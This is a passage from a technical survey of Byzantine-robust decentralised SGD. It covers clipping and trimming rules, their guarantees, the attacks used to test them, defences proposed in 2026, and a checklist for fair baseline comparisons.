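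Vaishnav and colleagues cite a method that protects the nodes' models with secret sharing, which splits each value into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The method assumes that every participant follows the algorithm. Combining this kind of privacy with protection against Byzantine nodes is hard, because a node that can't see its neighbours' individual models can't easily tell which one to discard.

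## How well do robust averaging rules work?

A robust aggregation rule replaces the weighted average in D-SGD with a calculation that limits how much a few false messages can change a node's model parameters. Most rules need an upper limit on how many of a node's neighbours may be Byzantine.

### Trimming, filtering and clipping

The simplest rules treat each parameter separately. With the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, a node discards the F largest and F smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, much as LeBlanc and colleagues' rule does for single numbers. A coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value. Yang, Bajwa and colleagues brought trimming to decentralised training with ByRDiE, which updates one parameter at a time, and BRIDGE, which updates all of them in every round. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*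 that trimming works only if the honest nodes are densely linked and each has mostly honest neighbours.

Other rules accept or reject whole models. In nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA), a node drops the b models farthest from its own and averages the rest. BALANCE accepts only models within a distance limit that tightens during training. IOS repeatedly removes the model farthest from the average of those that remain. UBAR first keeps the closest models, then runs them on the node's own data and keeps those with a low loss. The loss test makes sense only if the nodes hold similar data, because a model from an honest node that trained on other classes also has a high loss.

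Clipping keeps every message but limits its pull. In ClippedGossip, He and colleagues' method, node i updates its parameters by

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)

where "clip" shortens any difference longer than the threshold τᵢ to that length and keeps its direction. An honest neighbour with unusual data therefore loses some of its influence instead of all of it. CS+, which Gaucher and colleagues introduced in 2025, clips in the same way but sets the threshold differently. If every link has weight 1 and a node has at most b Byzantine neighbours, the threshold is the length of the 2b-th longest difference.

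### Why the rules should act on differences

Trimming and medians come from training with a central server, which receives every node's message and estimates the average of the honest ones. On a sparse graph, even a perfect filter would give a node only the plain average of its honest neighbourhood, and repeated plain averages don't preserve the network's mean (see the section on gossip). Gaucher and colleagues note that such methods need extra assumptions to work on sparse graphs, such as all nodes having the same loss.

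In this framework, node i applies the robust rule to the differences xⱼ − xᵢ between its neighbours' parameters and its own, then adds a multiple of the result to its parameters. The differences between two honest neighbours are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the mean of the honest nodes' parameters. Only the attackers' messages and the rule's changes to honest messages can shift that mean.

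The attackers' influence shrinks as the honest nodes get closer to each other. At most b of the 2b largest differences can come from attackers, so the CS+ threshold never exceeds the largest difference from an honest neighbour. If all honest neighbours already agree with a node, the threshold is zero and the attackers can't move the node.

### One step of CS+

Suppose a node holds the value 0 and has five neighbours, each with weight 1. Four are honest and hold 0.5, −0.8, 1 and −1.2, and the fifth is Byzantine and sends 50. With b = 1, the clipping threshold is the second-longest difference, 1.2. Clipping reduces the attacker's 50 to 1.2, so it affects the node no more than the honest neighbour at −1.2 does. The clipped differences add up to 0.7, compared with 49.5 without clipping and −0.5 for the honest neighbours alone. If the node moves by a sixth of the sum, it goes to 0.12 instead of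 8.25.

Dropping the longest difference would have given exactly the honest sum here. But an attacker who knows the rule can send a value just inside the honest range, such as 1.19.

| Attacker sends | Honest sum | Plain sum | Drop the longest | CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | 49.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.19 | −0.5 | 0.69 | 1.89 | 0.7 |

In the second case, the node drops the honest −1.2 and keeps the attacker's value, so it makes two errors that add up. Under CS+, the honest neighbour loses only 0.01 of its influence, and the error is half as large.

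### What the guarantees cover

Gaucher and colleagues measure a rule by a constant ρ. The squared error in its sum must be at most ρb times the weighted sum of the honest neighbours' squared differences. One averaging step then brings the honest nodes closer to their original average, provided that

a_H > 2ρb

where a_H is the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. CS+ has ρ = 2, and dropping the longest differences has ρ = 4. No rule can have ρ below 1, because that would break the limit a_H > 2b from the previous section.

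The table applies these conditions to a complete graph with 100 honest nodes and links of weight 1, where a_H = 100.

| Rule | Condition | Largest number of Byzantine nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | a_H > 2b | 49 |
| CS+ | a_H > 4b | 24 |
| NNA | a_H > 8b | 12 |
| ClippedGossip, ideal threshold | a_H > 8b | 12 |
| IOS | a_H ≥ 8b√h | 1 |

The first two rows match the thresholds of one-third and one-fifth in the previous section. Gaucher and colleagues take the condition for IOS from that method's own analysis. This condition gets stricter as the number of honest nodes h grows, so it is not very informative for large networks.

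The entry for ClippedGossip depends on a threshold that honest nodes can't compute. Its formula averages the squared differences over a node's honest neighbours and divides by the weight of its Byzantine ones, so the node would have to know which neighbours are Byzantine. The ClippedGossip paper also gives a practical threshold based on the closest neighbours, but its theorem doesn't cover that threshold. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls this a major problem because the results are very sensitive to the threshold. Gaucher and colleagues show that clipping with a different threshold, which also depends on knowing the honest neighbours, would reach ρ = 1 and so the limit for any algorithm.

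To run CS+, a node needs only b and local information. If the nodes use Metropolis–Hastings weights, they can safely move by half the clipped sum without knowing anything else about the graph. A Byzantine neighbour can lie about its degree, but the weight on its link to node i never exceeds 1/(dᵢ + 1). To tolerate attackers who stay silent, nodes can continue after receiving all but a total weight b of their messages, but the proven condition for CS+ then tightens to a_H > 8b.

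### Convergence and momentum

To train with CS+, each node takes a gradient step and then one robust averaging step. Write q for 4b/a_H, which reaches 1 where the guarantee ends, and γ for a_H divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian. Leaving out constants, Gaucher and colleagues bound the average squared gradient of the honest nodes' loss, at each honest node's own parameters, by

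Lσ/(γ(1 − q)√T) + ζ²/(γ²(1 − q)²)

The second term is the error that remains however long training runs. On the complete graph with 100 honest nodes, where γ = 1, this error is 3.7ζ² with 12 attackers and 25ζ² with 20.

This bound overstates the harm from weak attacks, because its second term is still about ζ²/γ² when the attackers have almost no weight. Taking about 1/(γ(1 − q)) averaging steps per gradient step, up to a logarithmic factor, reduces the remaining error to order qζ²/γ for small q. This error vanishes as the attackers' weight goes to zero, but the nodes send many more messages. ClippedGossip's bound has a similar remainder, of order δζ²/γ², where δ is the largest Byzantine weight at any honest node and γ is the spectral gap of the honest subgraph.

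Both methods use momentum, which here means a running average of a node's stochastic gradients:

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

The node then steps along mᵢ, a running average of its gradients, instead of gᵢ. Honest gradients vary from one minibatch to the next, and an attacker can hide a steady bias within that variation. Averaging over many rounds removes much of the variation but leaves the bias, which is then easier to limit. For independent noise, β = 0.9 cuts the variance to about 5% of its original value, and β = 0.99 cuts it to 0.5%. Momentum also helps when there are no attackers. He and colleagues' bound for that case has a smaller noise term than the 2020 bound for D-SGD when the target accuracy is high.

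### Tests against attacks

Researchers test these rules with simulated attackers who know the honest models. Some send random vectors or train on wrong labels. "A Little Is Enough" shifts parameters by an amount within the honest nodes' normal spread, while "Fall of Empires" reverses the direction of the honest average. Dissensus, from He and colleagues, uses the graph to push each honest node away from its honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues' Spectral Heterogeneity attack amplifies the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly, which tends to split the network where it is most weakly connected.

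A poor averaging rule can look perfect against a crude attack, because if it filters out every false message, the honest nodes are running ordinary D-SGD among themselves. Gaucher and colleagues therefore tuned the strength of each attack separately for every honest node.

The main test graph had two fully connected groups of 13 honest nodes, with each node linked to eight in the other group, which gives a_H = 16. On this graph, the guarantee for CS+ covers up to three Byzantine neighbours per node. On MNIST, the Spectral Heterogeneity attack harmed ClippedGossip, IOS and the rule that drops the longest differences more than Dissensus or A Little Is Enough did. CS+ was highly resilient, and the rules broke down in the order that the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, with 16 honest nodes, the two attacks that exploit the graph affected training loss but not always test accuracy. Each training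 result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

In their own MNIST tests, He and colleagues placed two attackers on two small graphs with 9 or 10 honest nodes that held different data. ClippedGossip did best overall, followed by the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the received models.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* gives figures for a larger network of 150 nodes, a fifth of them Byzantine. Each pair of nodes was linked with probability one-half, and all honest nodes held similar data. The table shows the percentage accuracy on MNIST of the honest nodes' averaged model.

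| Attack | No defence | UBAR | IOS | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on very noisy images | 65.0 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 86.5 |
| Biased, noisy gradients | 37.3 | 93.3 | 76.3 | 97.3 |
| Reversed gradients | 10.4 | 93.0 | 10.9 | 97.2 |

No rule was best against all three attacks, and IOS gave almost no protection against reversed gradients. The paper attributes the weaker results of IOS and UBAR to their need for an exact estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours, which varies from node to node on a random graph.

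### Pulling models from random peers

A fixed graph lets attackers surround a chosen victim. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* avoids this with RPEL, a method from October 2025 that changes each node's neighbours every round. Each node takes a momentum step, requests models from s randomly chosen peers and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Attackers can't flood the network because they can't send a model to a node that hasn't requested one.

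Choosing peers at random also removes the main objection to averaging models directly. The peers are a sample of the whole network, so the average of the honest peers' models equals, in expectation, the average over all honest nodes. In the RPEL experiments, each node first replaces every model it receives with an average of the models closest to that model, then takes a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) shows that the first step is a round of robust gossip that one machine simulates among the models it holds.

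Nodes must sample enough peers that no honest node draws a majority of attackers in any round. With 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, and s = 15 sampled peers, a node combines 16 models, including its own, and can tolerate at most seven from attackers. Over 200 rounds, the 90 honest nodes draw 18,000 samples, and the chance that any of these contains eight or more attackers is about 2.6%.

For a fixed share of attackers, the number of peers each node contacts per round, s, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, n. The network therefore sends on the order of n log n messages per round, instead of the n² needed if every node contacted every other. With 100,000 nodes, 10% of them attackers, and 30 peers per node, there is about a 94% chance that every honest node has an honest majority throughout 200 rounds. Each round then takes three million messages instead of ten billion.

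However, besides an honest majority, RPEL's convergence theorem requires the rule's error constant plus one over the guaranteed number of honest models to be below one-sixth. With nine honest models out of 16, the constant would have to be below 0.06, but the known rules only achieve constants on the order of the attackers' share, which is 0.44 here. The experiments therefore fall well outside the theorem's conditions.

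RPEL reached very high accuracy on MNIST against three attacks, both with 10 attackers among 100 nodes and with 6 among 30 (20%). On CIFAR-10, with 3 attackers among 20 nodes, accuracy was close to 75%, and pulling from six peers worked about as well as pulling from all 19. With the same number of links, RPEL was also more robust than methods on fixed graphs, especially when the graphs were sparse. But it only works if every node can reach every other, which rules out uses such as sensor networks with short-range radios.

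### Defences from 2026

Robust averaging leaves an error because it keeps mixing in suspicious messages. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* proposes a method, DRSGD-ByMI, that identifies the attackers and cuts them off. Training starts with a robust rule such as UBAR. Each node then computes one gradient on each half of its reserved data and sends both to its neighbours. An honest node's gradients differ from other nodes' only by chance, so its two gradients should deviate in unrelated ways, whereas corrupted data should push both in the same direction. The nodes then cut the suspicious links and continue training without a robust rule.

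In the 150-node MNIST test, this method reached 96.9% to 97.6% accuracy under every attack, whichever of the three rules it started with. It also cut many links to honest nodes, which made up about 40% of the rejected neighbours in one case, but the graph was dense enough to tolerate the loss. The proof of exact convergence assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, because otherwise unusual honest data would look like an attack. The proof also treats an attacker as a node with bad data, so it doesn't cover one that behaves well until the detection phase ends.

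*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) instead makes all honest nodes use the same set of messages. In its system, DFL-C, each node repeats the messages it receives to the others. If a sender gives different versions to different nodes, no version gets enough matching repeats, and the network leaves that sender out. With N nodes, of which F are Byzantine, the nodes then agree on a common set of at least N − F updates and weight each one by how close it is to the others and how steady it has been over time. This requires N ≥ 3F + 1.

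With ten nodes holding very different Fashion-MNIST data, DFL-C's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.3% when some nodes trained on wrong labels. BALANCE's average accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, and its worst node reached only 35%. DFL-C had more information in this comparison, because its nodes receive messages from the whole network while BALANCE's receive them from five neighbours. DFL-C also loses the main saving of D-SGD, because its communication grows at least with the square of the number of nodes. Li and colleagues tested it on at most 13 nodes.

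For mobile networks, Vaishnav and colleagues propose DMTT, which judges neighbours by their reports about the network as well as by their models. If node j has just sent node i a message but leaves i out of its reported list of neighbours, i lowers its trust in j. Each node trains a model for its own data, so training alone is the natural baseline. On smartphone activity data from 100 simulated clients, training alone gave about 92% accuracy. DMTT did better than this with 10% to 30% attackers, but its accuracy fell to between 88% and 91% with 40% to 60% attackers, although the paper's abstract says that it beats training alone throughout. BALANCE fell to 54% with 40% attackers, and UBAR to 23% with 80% attackers. The attackers added very large random noise to their models, which is easier to detect than a bias that stays within the spread of honest models.

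*FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers links that distort the parameters they carry. Its 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, form a ring, but each node hears from the 66 before it, so the graph is far denser than an ordinary ring. Each node excludes any model with even one parameter far from the coordinate-wise median, ranks the rest by loss on its own data and averages the best 33.

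FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST and 32.8% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10. Basil, an earlier method that keeps only the single best model, reached 29.4% to 38.1% on MNIST and 10.0% to 30.5% on CIFAR-10. Much of this gap comes from noise on the links rather than from the attackers. When attackers sent random models, Basil rejected all of them and still got worse, as it did with no attackers. FedSharp averages 33 models, which removes much of that noise.

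*Giskard* (2026) combines robust averaging with privacy in large networks, and *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) applies it to gradient tracking.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Protection against attackers adds overhead in every round, even when there are none, and the extra links are often the largest part of it. In a large network, no algorithm can withstand one Byzantine neighbour per node unless each node also has at least seven honest ones, and the guarantee for CS+ requires at least 11. Under CS+, each node therefore sends about 12 full models per round, compared with one on the one-peer exponential graph and slightly less than two in a ring all-reduce. In the 100-node test of RPEL, each node receives 15 models per round.

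Robust rules can also block information from honest nodes. Lie He and colleagues tested this on a "dumbbell", two fully connected groups joined by one link, with no attackers. One group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. With the geometric median, the trimmed mean or an earlier version of UBAR, the first group's accuracy stopped at 50%, because these rules always treated the model from across the link as an outlier. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain averaging. Adding a second link between the groups didn't help the other three rules. Those three all passed 50% only when the nodes also averaged random batches of messages before applying the rule.

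Similar data don't fully solve the problem. On CIFAR-10 with similar data in both groups, the average model within each group was over 80% accurate under the geometric median and the trimmed mean, but the average model over both groups was less than 30% accurate. The groups had converged to different solutions, and the rules had prevented their models from moving closer together.

Clipping has the same weakness if the nodes prepare for attackers who aren't there. ClippedGossip's ideal threshold grows without limit as the Byzantine weight goes to zero, so in theory clipping does no harm when the threshold is set for a network without attackers. But with CS+ and b = 1, a node at the end of the dumbbell's link would shorten the difference from the other group to the length of the longest difference within its own, so almost nothing would cross the link once its own group agreed.

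## How is decentralised SGD used as a baseline, and what makes the comparison fair?

Most methods in the preceding sections add something to D-SGD, such as a correction for uneven data, compressed messages or a defence against attackers. Researchers usually run D-SGD alongside the new method to measure the addition's effect. The meaning of a better result than D-SGD's depends on what was added, and ordinary choices about tuning and evaluation can determine which method does better.

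### What a win over D-SGD shows

Papers on gradient tracking use D-SGD as the uncorrected baseline. If tracking does better when the nodes hold very different data and only equally well when they hold similar data, it has probably removed D-SGD's bias. But tracking sends two vectors to each neighbour per gradient step, and with the same traffic D-SGD could average twice. In the two-node example with local minima at 1 and −1, D-SGD with η = 0.1 settles at a mean of −0.435 instead of the optimum, −0.5. With two averaging rounds per gradient step, it settles at −0.476. Tracking is still more accurate, but its advantage at equal traffic is little more than a third of its advantage at equal gradient steps.

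In work on compressed gossip, D-SGD is the uncompressed baseline and normally does better per round than the compressed method. A compressed method succeeds if it saves a lot of traffic and loses little accuracy. If it beats D-SGD on the same graph after the same number of rounds, a reader should first suspect that D-SGD was badly tuned. A harder test is to compare the two methods after they have sent the same number of bytes, with D-SGD exchanging full parameters less often.

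Outperforming undefended D-SGD under attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because a single node that always reports the same value can pull the whole network towards that value. The undefended run is more useful for checking the attack, since an attack is too weak to test a defence if D-SGD still does well under it. The run can also show that a defence does harm. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor could succeed more often against BALANCE than against plain averaging. They suggest that BALANCE's filter can favour malicious models that stay within its distance limit.

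When a study compares D-SGD with all-reduce or federated averaging, D-SGD is the method being tested and the other method is the baseline. Equal accuracy is then a good result, but the study must also show a benefit, such as shorter training time or no dependence on a server. Equal accuracy is also the target in some papers on new decentralised methods. Li and colleagues, for example, want DFL-C to match the accuracy of centralised federated learning, and use BALANCE as the method to beat on robustness.

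### Reference runs

Comparing D-SGD with all-reduce shows how much worse a model gets when averaging is incomplete. With plain SGD, all-reduce is the same method as D-SGD on a complete graph with equal weights, so one run serves for both. With Adam the two differ, and a separate run on the complete graph distinguishes the effect of local Adam steps from the effect of a sparse graph, as in the DAdam results. *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) introduces DBench, a framework for such controlled comparisons across graphs and training scales.

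Comparing decentralised SGD with nodes that train alone tests whether communication helps. Each node trains on its own data, and its model is then tested on the whole network's data. Zhu and colleagues average these accuracies over the nodes. Averaging the isolated nodes' parameters instead would make the baseline unfairly weak, because the resulting model had almost zero accuracy in their experiment. If all nodes share the same data, the comparison measures the speedup, and the study should also state how many gradients each run used.

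Studies of attacks need an attack-free run for comparison. Gabrielli and Tolomei use the same initial parameters, data split and random choices in both runs and take the difference in accuracy at each node, so a lucky start isn't mistaken for robustness. But the nodes that attack in one run contribute honest data in the other. If they hold data that no other node has, even a perfect defence can't recover that contribution, and D-SGD among the honest nodes alone is a fairer baseline. A further run, with the defence switched on but no attackers, measures how much the defence itself reduces accuracy.

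### Step sizes and other settings

*Distributed Grid Search for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2026) points out that a poor step size can make a decentralised algorithm slow or unstable, and that step sizes that differ between nodes may do the same. The best step size also depends on the method, the graph and the number of nodes, so a fair study tunes it separately for each combination.

*Performance Analysis of Decentralized Federated Learning Deployments* (2025) instead finds the best settings on a single machine and reuses them on five devices. This keeps the runs consistent but favours the single machine. In Vogels and colleagues' noisy quadratic example, 32 nodes with exact averaging achieve a 24-fold speedup over one node, but only a twofold speedup if they keep the single node's step size.

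A coarse search over step sizes can also distort a comparison between graphs. Takezawa and colleagues chose the step size for their Fashion-MNIST runs from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With the same three values in the quadratic example, the complete graph does best at 0.1, where its squared error falls by 16% per round. The error on a 32-node ring slowly grows at that step size, so the ring has to use 0.01, and its error falls by only 2% per round. The complete graph then looks eight times as fast as the ring, but with finely tuned step sizes the reductions are 24% and 8%, which makes it three times as fast. Nothing suggests that the coarse search changed the ranking on Fashion-MNIST, but a finer search would rule that out.

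A method with more settings to tune is also more likely to get a good result by chance. In the SPICE paper, Cagnasso and colleagues searched six inner step sizes, three outer step sizes and three momentum values for the small model, which makes 54 combinations. A method that tunes only the inner step size has six. If all combinations were equally good and runs varied by 0.011, the best of 54 would have a loss about 0.01 lower than the best of six. That gap is small compared with most of the differences in the paper, but not compared with the smallest.

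### Momentum or Adam

A new method with momentum should be compared with a baseline that also has momentum, but adding momentum doesn't always make D-SGD stronger. Ghaderyan and Werner (2026) note in *DPA* that it can make D-SGD worse when the nodes hold different data, because each node's momentum pushes it further in its own direction. Quasi-global momentum avoids much of this problem. Each node computes its momentum from the change in its parameters after averaging, so the momentum reflects its neighbours' steps as well as its own. This requires no extra communication.

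Ghaderyan and Werner compare DPA with D-SGD, gradient tracking, a version of gradient tracking with momentum, and two methods that use quasi-global momentum. DPA's main components are quasi-global momentum and a running average of the parameters, so beating only plain D-SGD would not have shown whether the averaging contributed anything.

### Graph, data and number of nodes

A result for "a ring" depends on the weights as well as the links. As the section on gossip showed, better weights cut the averaging time on a 16-node ring by about a third. The number of nodes can matter even more. In the ring experiments in *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks*, D-SGD's final error with 4 nodes was less than half of DAT-SGD's, but adding more nodes made D-SGD worse, while DAT-SGD improved up to 25 nodes. A test on 4 nodes could therefore favour the method that does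 worse on larger rings. Very small networks can also hide the effect of the graph. *LoDAdaC* (2026) compares rings and square grids with 4, 9 and 16 nodes, but with 4 nodes the ring and the grid are the same graph.

Many studies create uneven data by drawing each node's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even they are. If α applies to each of ten equally common classes, two random examples on the same node belong to the same class with probability

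(α + 1)/(10α + 1)

When a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α sets each node's mix of ten classes, the probability that two random examples on the same node share a class is 25% for α = 0.5, 55% for α = 0.1 and 92% for α = 0.01, compared with 10% for perfectly even data. *LoDAdaC* reports that many runs failed to reach adequate accuracy at α = 0.5, although they had about five times as many communication rounds as the runs with even data. Ghaderyan and Werner's hardest tests use α = 0.01. The value of α alone can be ambiguous, because α = 0.1 gives 92% instead of 55% if the code divides α among the ten classes.

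### Which model to evaluate

D-SGD ends with n models, and its apparent disadvantage can be several times larger if the experimenter tests each model separately instead of testing their average. In the two-node example, the nodes settle at −0.304 and −0.565. The excess losses of these two models average 0.021, but the averaged model has an excess loss of only 0.004. Gradient tracking reaches zero by either measure, so its advantage over D-SGD looks about five times as large when the experimenter tests each model separately.

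Whether to evaluate the averaged model or each node's own model depends on how the models will be used. If the network produces one final model for use elsewhere, the average is the natural output, and the traffic count should include the communication needed to compute it. If each sensor or phone will use its own model, the average is irrelevant unless the nodes can compute it. The mean accuracy over nodes can also hide a few that do badly, so *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* reports the worst node's accuracy as well.

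### Equal rounds, bytes or time

In each iteration, full DPA sends two vectors to every neighbour, while D-SGD sends one. DPA therefore sends twice as much data over the same number of iterations, and takes half as many gradient steps for the same traffic. To account for this, Ghaderyan and Werner test a variant, DPA-1G, that sends one vector per iteration and uses every fifth iteration to average the output models instead of taking a gradient step. They also compare all methods at the same total communication. In that comparison, on a 16-node ring with α = 0.01, full DPA was more accurate than the best baseline by 7.48 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16.03 points on CIFAR-100.

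Extra traffic can't explain these gains, but the step-size schedule might explain part of them. DPA used a constant step size after a warm-up, while the baselines followed a different schedule. Running the baselines with both schedules would separate the schedule's effect from DPA's.

Methods that send the same number of bytes can still take different amounts of time, because of latency, waiting and compression. If a method is meant to speed up training, the most direct test is to give each method the same number of hours on the same hardware, as Cagnasso and colleagues did for SPICE and all-reduce.

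### GASLoC and the adapted Adam baseline

DAdam exchanges parameters after every local step, whereas GASLoC can take 30 steps between exchanges. To compare them in that setting, Cagnasso and colleagues created Local-DAdam. Replica i starts a block at xᵢ and reaches yᵢ after its local steps. With an outer step size of 1, it then moves to

yᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

With one local step, this is ordinary DAdam. After 30 steps, the correction is out of date because it uses the disagreement from before the block.

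Suppose two replicas, weighted equally in the average, start at 0 and 2, and local training on the same data brings them to 0.9 and 1.1. Averaging now would put both at 1. Local-DAdam instead applies the correction based on their starting values, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. They end at 1.9 and 0.1, much further apart than before the exchange. The example is extreme because local training has already removed most of the disagreement, but it shows how a delayed correction can drive replicas apart.

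Cagnasso and colleagues describe Local-DAdam as an adaptation of the original algorithm, so its poor results with 30 steps are weak evidence against decentralised Adam in general. They also ran GASLoC with plain SGD as the outer optimiser, which corrects the disagreement after the block, and found that momentum did better. That comparison isolates the benefit of outer momentum much more cleanly than the one with Local-DAdam.

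The one-step comparison uses DAdam as its designers intended, and which method has the lower loss depends on the graph. For the small model with 16 replicas, DAdam had the lower loss on a ring (3.33 against 3.36) and on a complete graph (3.25 against 3.29), while GASLoC had the lower loss with two random peers (3.22 against 3.28). With the larger model, GASLoC also had the lower loss on the ring. A study that tested only one graph or one model size could have supported either method.

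The tuning for the larger model slightly favoured the centralised references. Cagnasso and colleagues tuned step size and weight decay for all-reduce and DiLoCo, but kept weight decay fixed for GASLoC and both versions of DAdam.

### SPICE and CHOCO-SGD on a complete graph

SPICE changes each replica's peers every round, which CHOCO-SGD can't easily do. Cagnasso and colleagues therefore ran CHOCO-SGD on a complete graph, arguing that a fixed sparse graph such as a ring would put it at a large disadvantage in mixing. A complete graph gives CHOCO-SGD the best connectivity but also the most traffic. With 128 replicas, each replica sends its message to 127 others, which amounts to about 6.9 full models per step if the positions of the entries take the same space as in SPICE. A SPICE replica sends the equivalent of 3.5 full models per step with 64 peers and 0.22 with four.

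SPICE had a lower loss with less traffic, so CHOCO-SGD's extra traffic didn't decide the result. CHOCO-SGD's consensus step size, γ, might have contributed to its higher loss. On a complete graph with equal weights, each replica moves only a fraction γ of the way towards the average of the public copies, so a small γ cancels much of the benefit of the dense graph. The paper's search grids cover the inner step size, the outer step size and outer momentum, but not γ.

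A hypercube would have been a useful middle option, and it was possible because all the tested numbers of replicas are powers of two. With 128 replicas, each node has seven neighbours and the spectral gap is 0.25. CHOCO-SGD would send about 0.38 full models per step, 18 times less than on the complete graph.

CHOCO-SGD also lacks SPICE's outer momentum, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the way SPICE compresses messages. SparseLoCo, a compressed method with global averaging, has the same problem as a baseline because Cagnasso and colleagues ran it without outer momentum and with one local step. GASLoC is the closer control because SPICE becomes GASLoC when it sends every parameter, but isolating the effect of compression still requires using the same number of peers for both.

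### How recent papers specify the baseline

The table shows how six papers from 2025 and 2026 set up D-SGD or the decentralised methods they used in its place.

| Paper | Network | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eisen and colleagues, least squares | Ring, torus and one-peer exponential graph | Best of seven step sizes for each method and graph, 100,000 iterations, three seeds |
| *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* | Ring and torus, up to 100 nodes | Step size tuned for each method and configuration, 100,000 rounds |
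| Takezawa and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 25 nodes on ring-based graphs | Best of three step sizes |
| *Performance Analysis of Decentralized Federated Learning Deployments* | Five devices | Settings and limit on epochs from a single machine |
| Ghaderyan and Werner, equal-traffic test | 16-node ring | Same total communication, different step-size schedule from DPA |
| Cagnasso and colleagues, SPICE | Complete graph for DAdam and CHOCO-SGD, 8 to 128 replicas | Peak step size tuned for each method, same number of training tokens, one seed |

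The least-squares studies specify their baselines most thoroughly, probably because each run takes little compute. Even in these studies, how well D-SGD performs depends on the graph. Eisen and colleagues found that its error grew with the number of nodes on the torus but stayed fairly stable on the one-peer exponential graph.

Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed seven earlier papers on attacks and found no common rule for placing the attackers. Some papers placed them at random, others fixed their positions in advance, and one, in some of its graphs, placed them on the nodes with the most links. Two defences with similar scores relative to undefended D-SGD may therefore have been tested against very different threats.

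### Reporting checklist

A study that uses D-SGD as a baseline should state:

- the exact update, including the order of averaging and gradient step, any momentum or Adam, and the number of local steps
- the graph, its weights and the number of nodes
- how the data were split, including the meaning of α and the random seed
- the settings searched for every method, the step-size schedule and the number of tuning runs
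- gradients computed, bytes sent per node and elapsed time
- whether the score belongs to the nodes' own models, the worst of them or their average
- the results of all-reduce and of training alone
- for attacks, the attackers' positions and strength, and attack-free results with and without the defence
- the number of repeated runs and the spread between them
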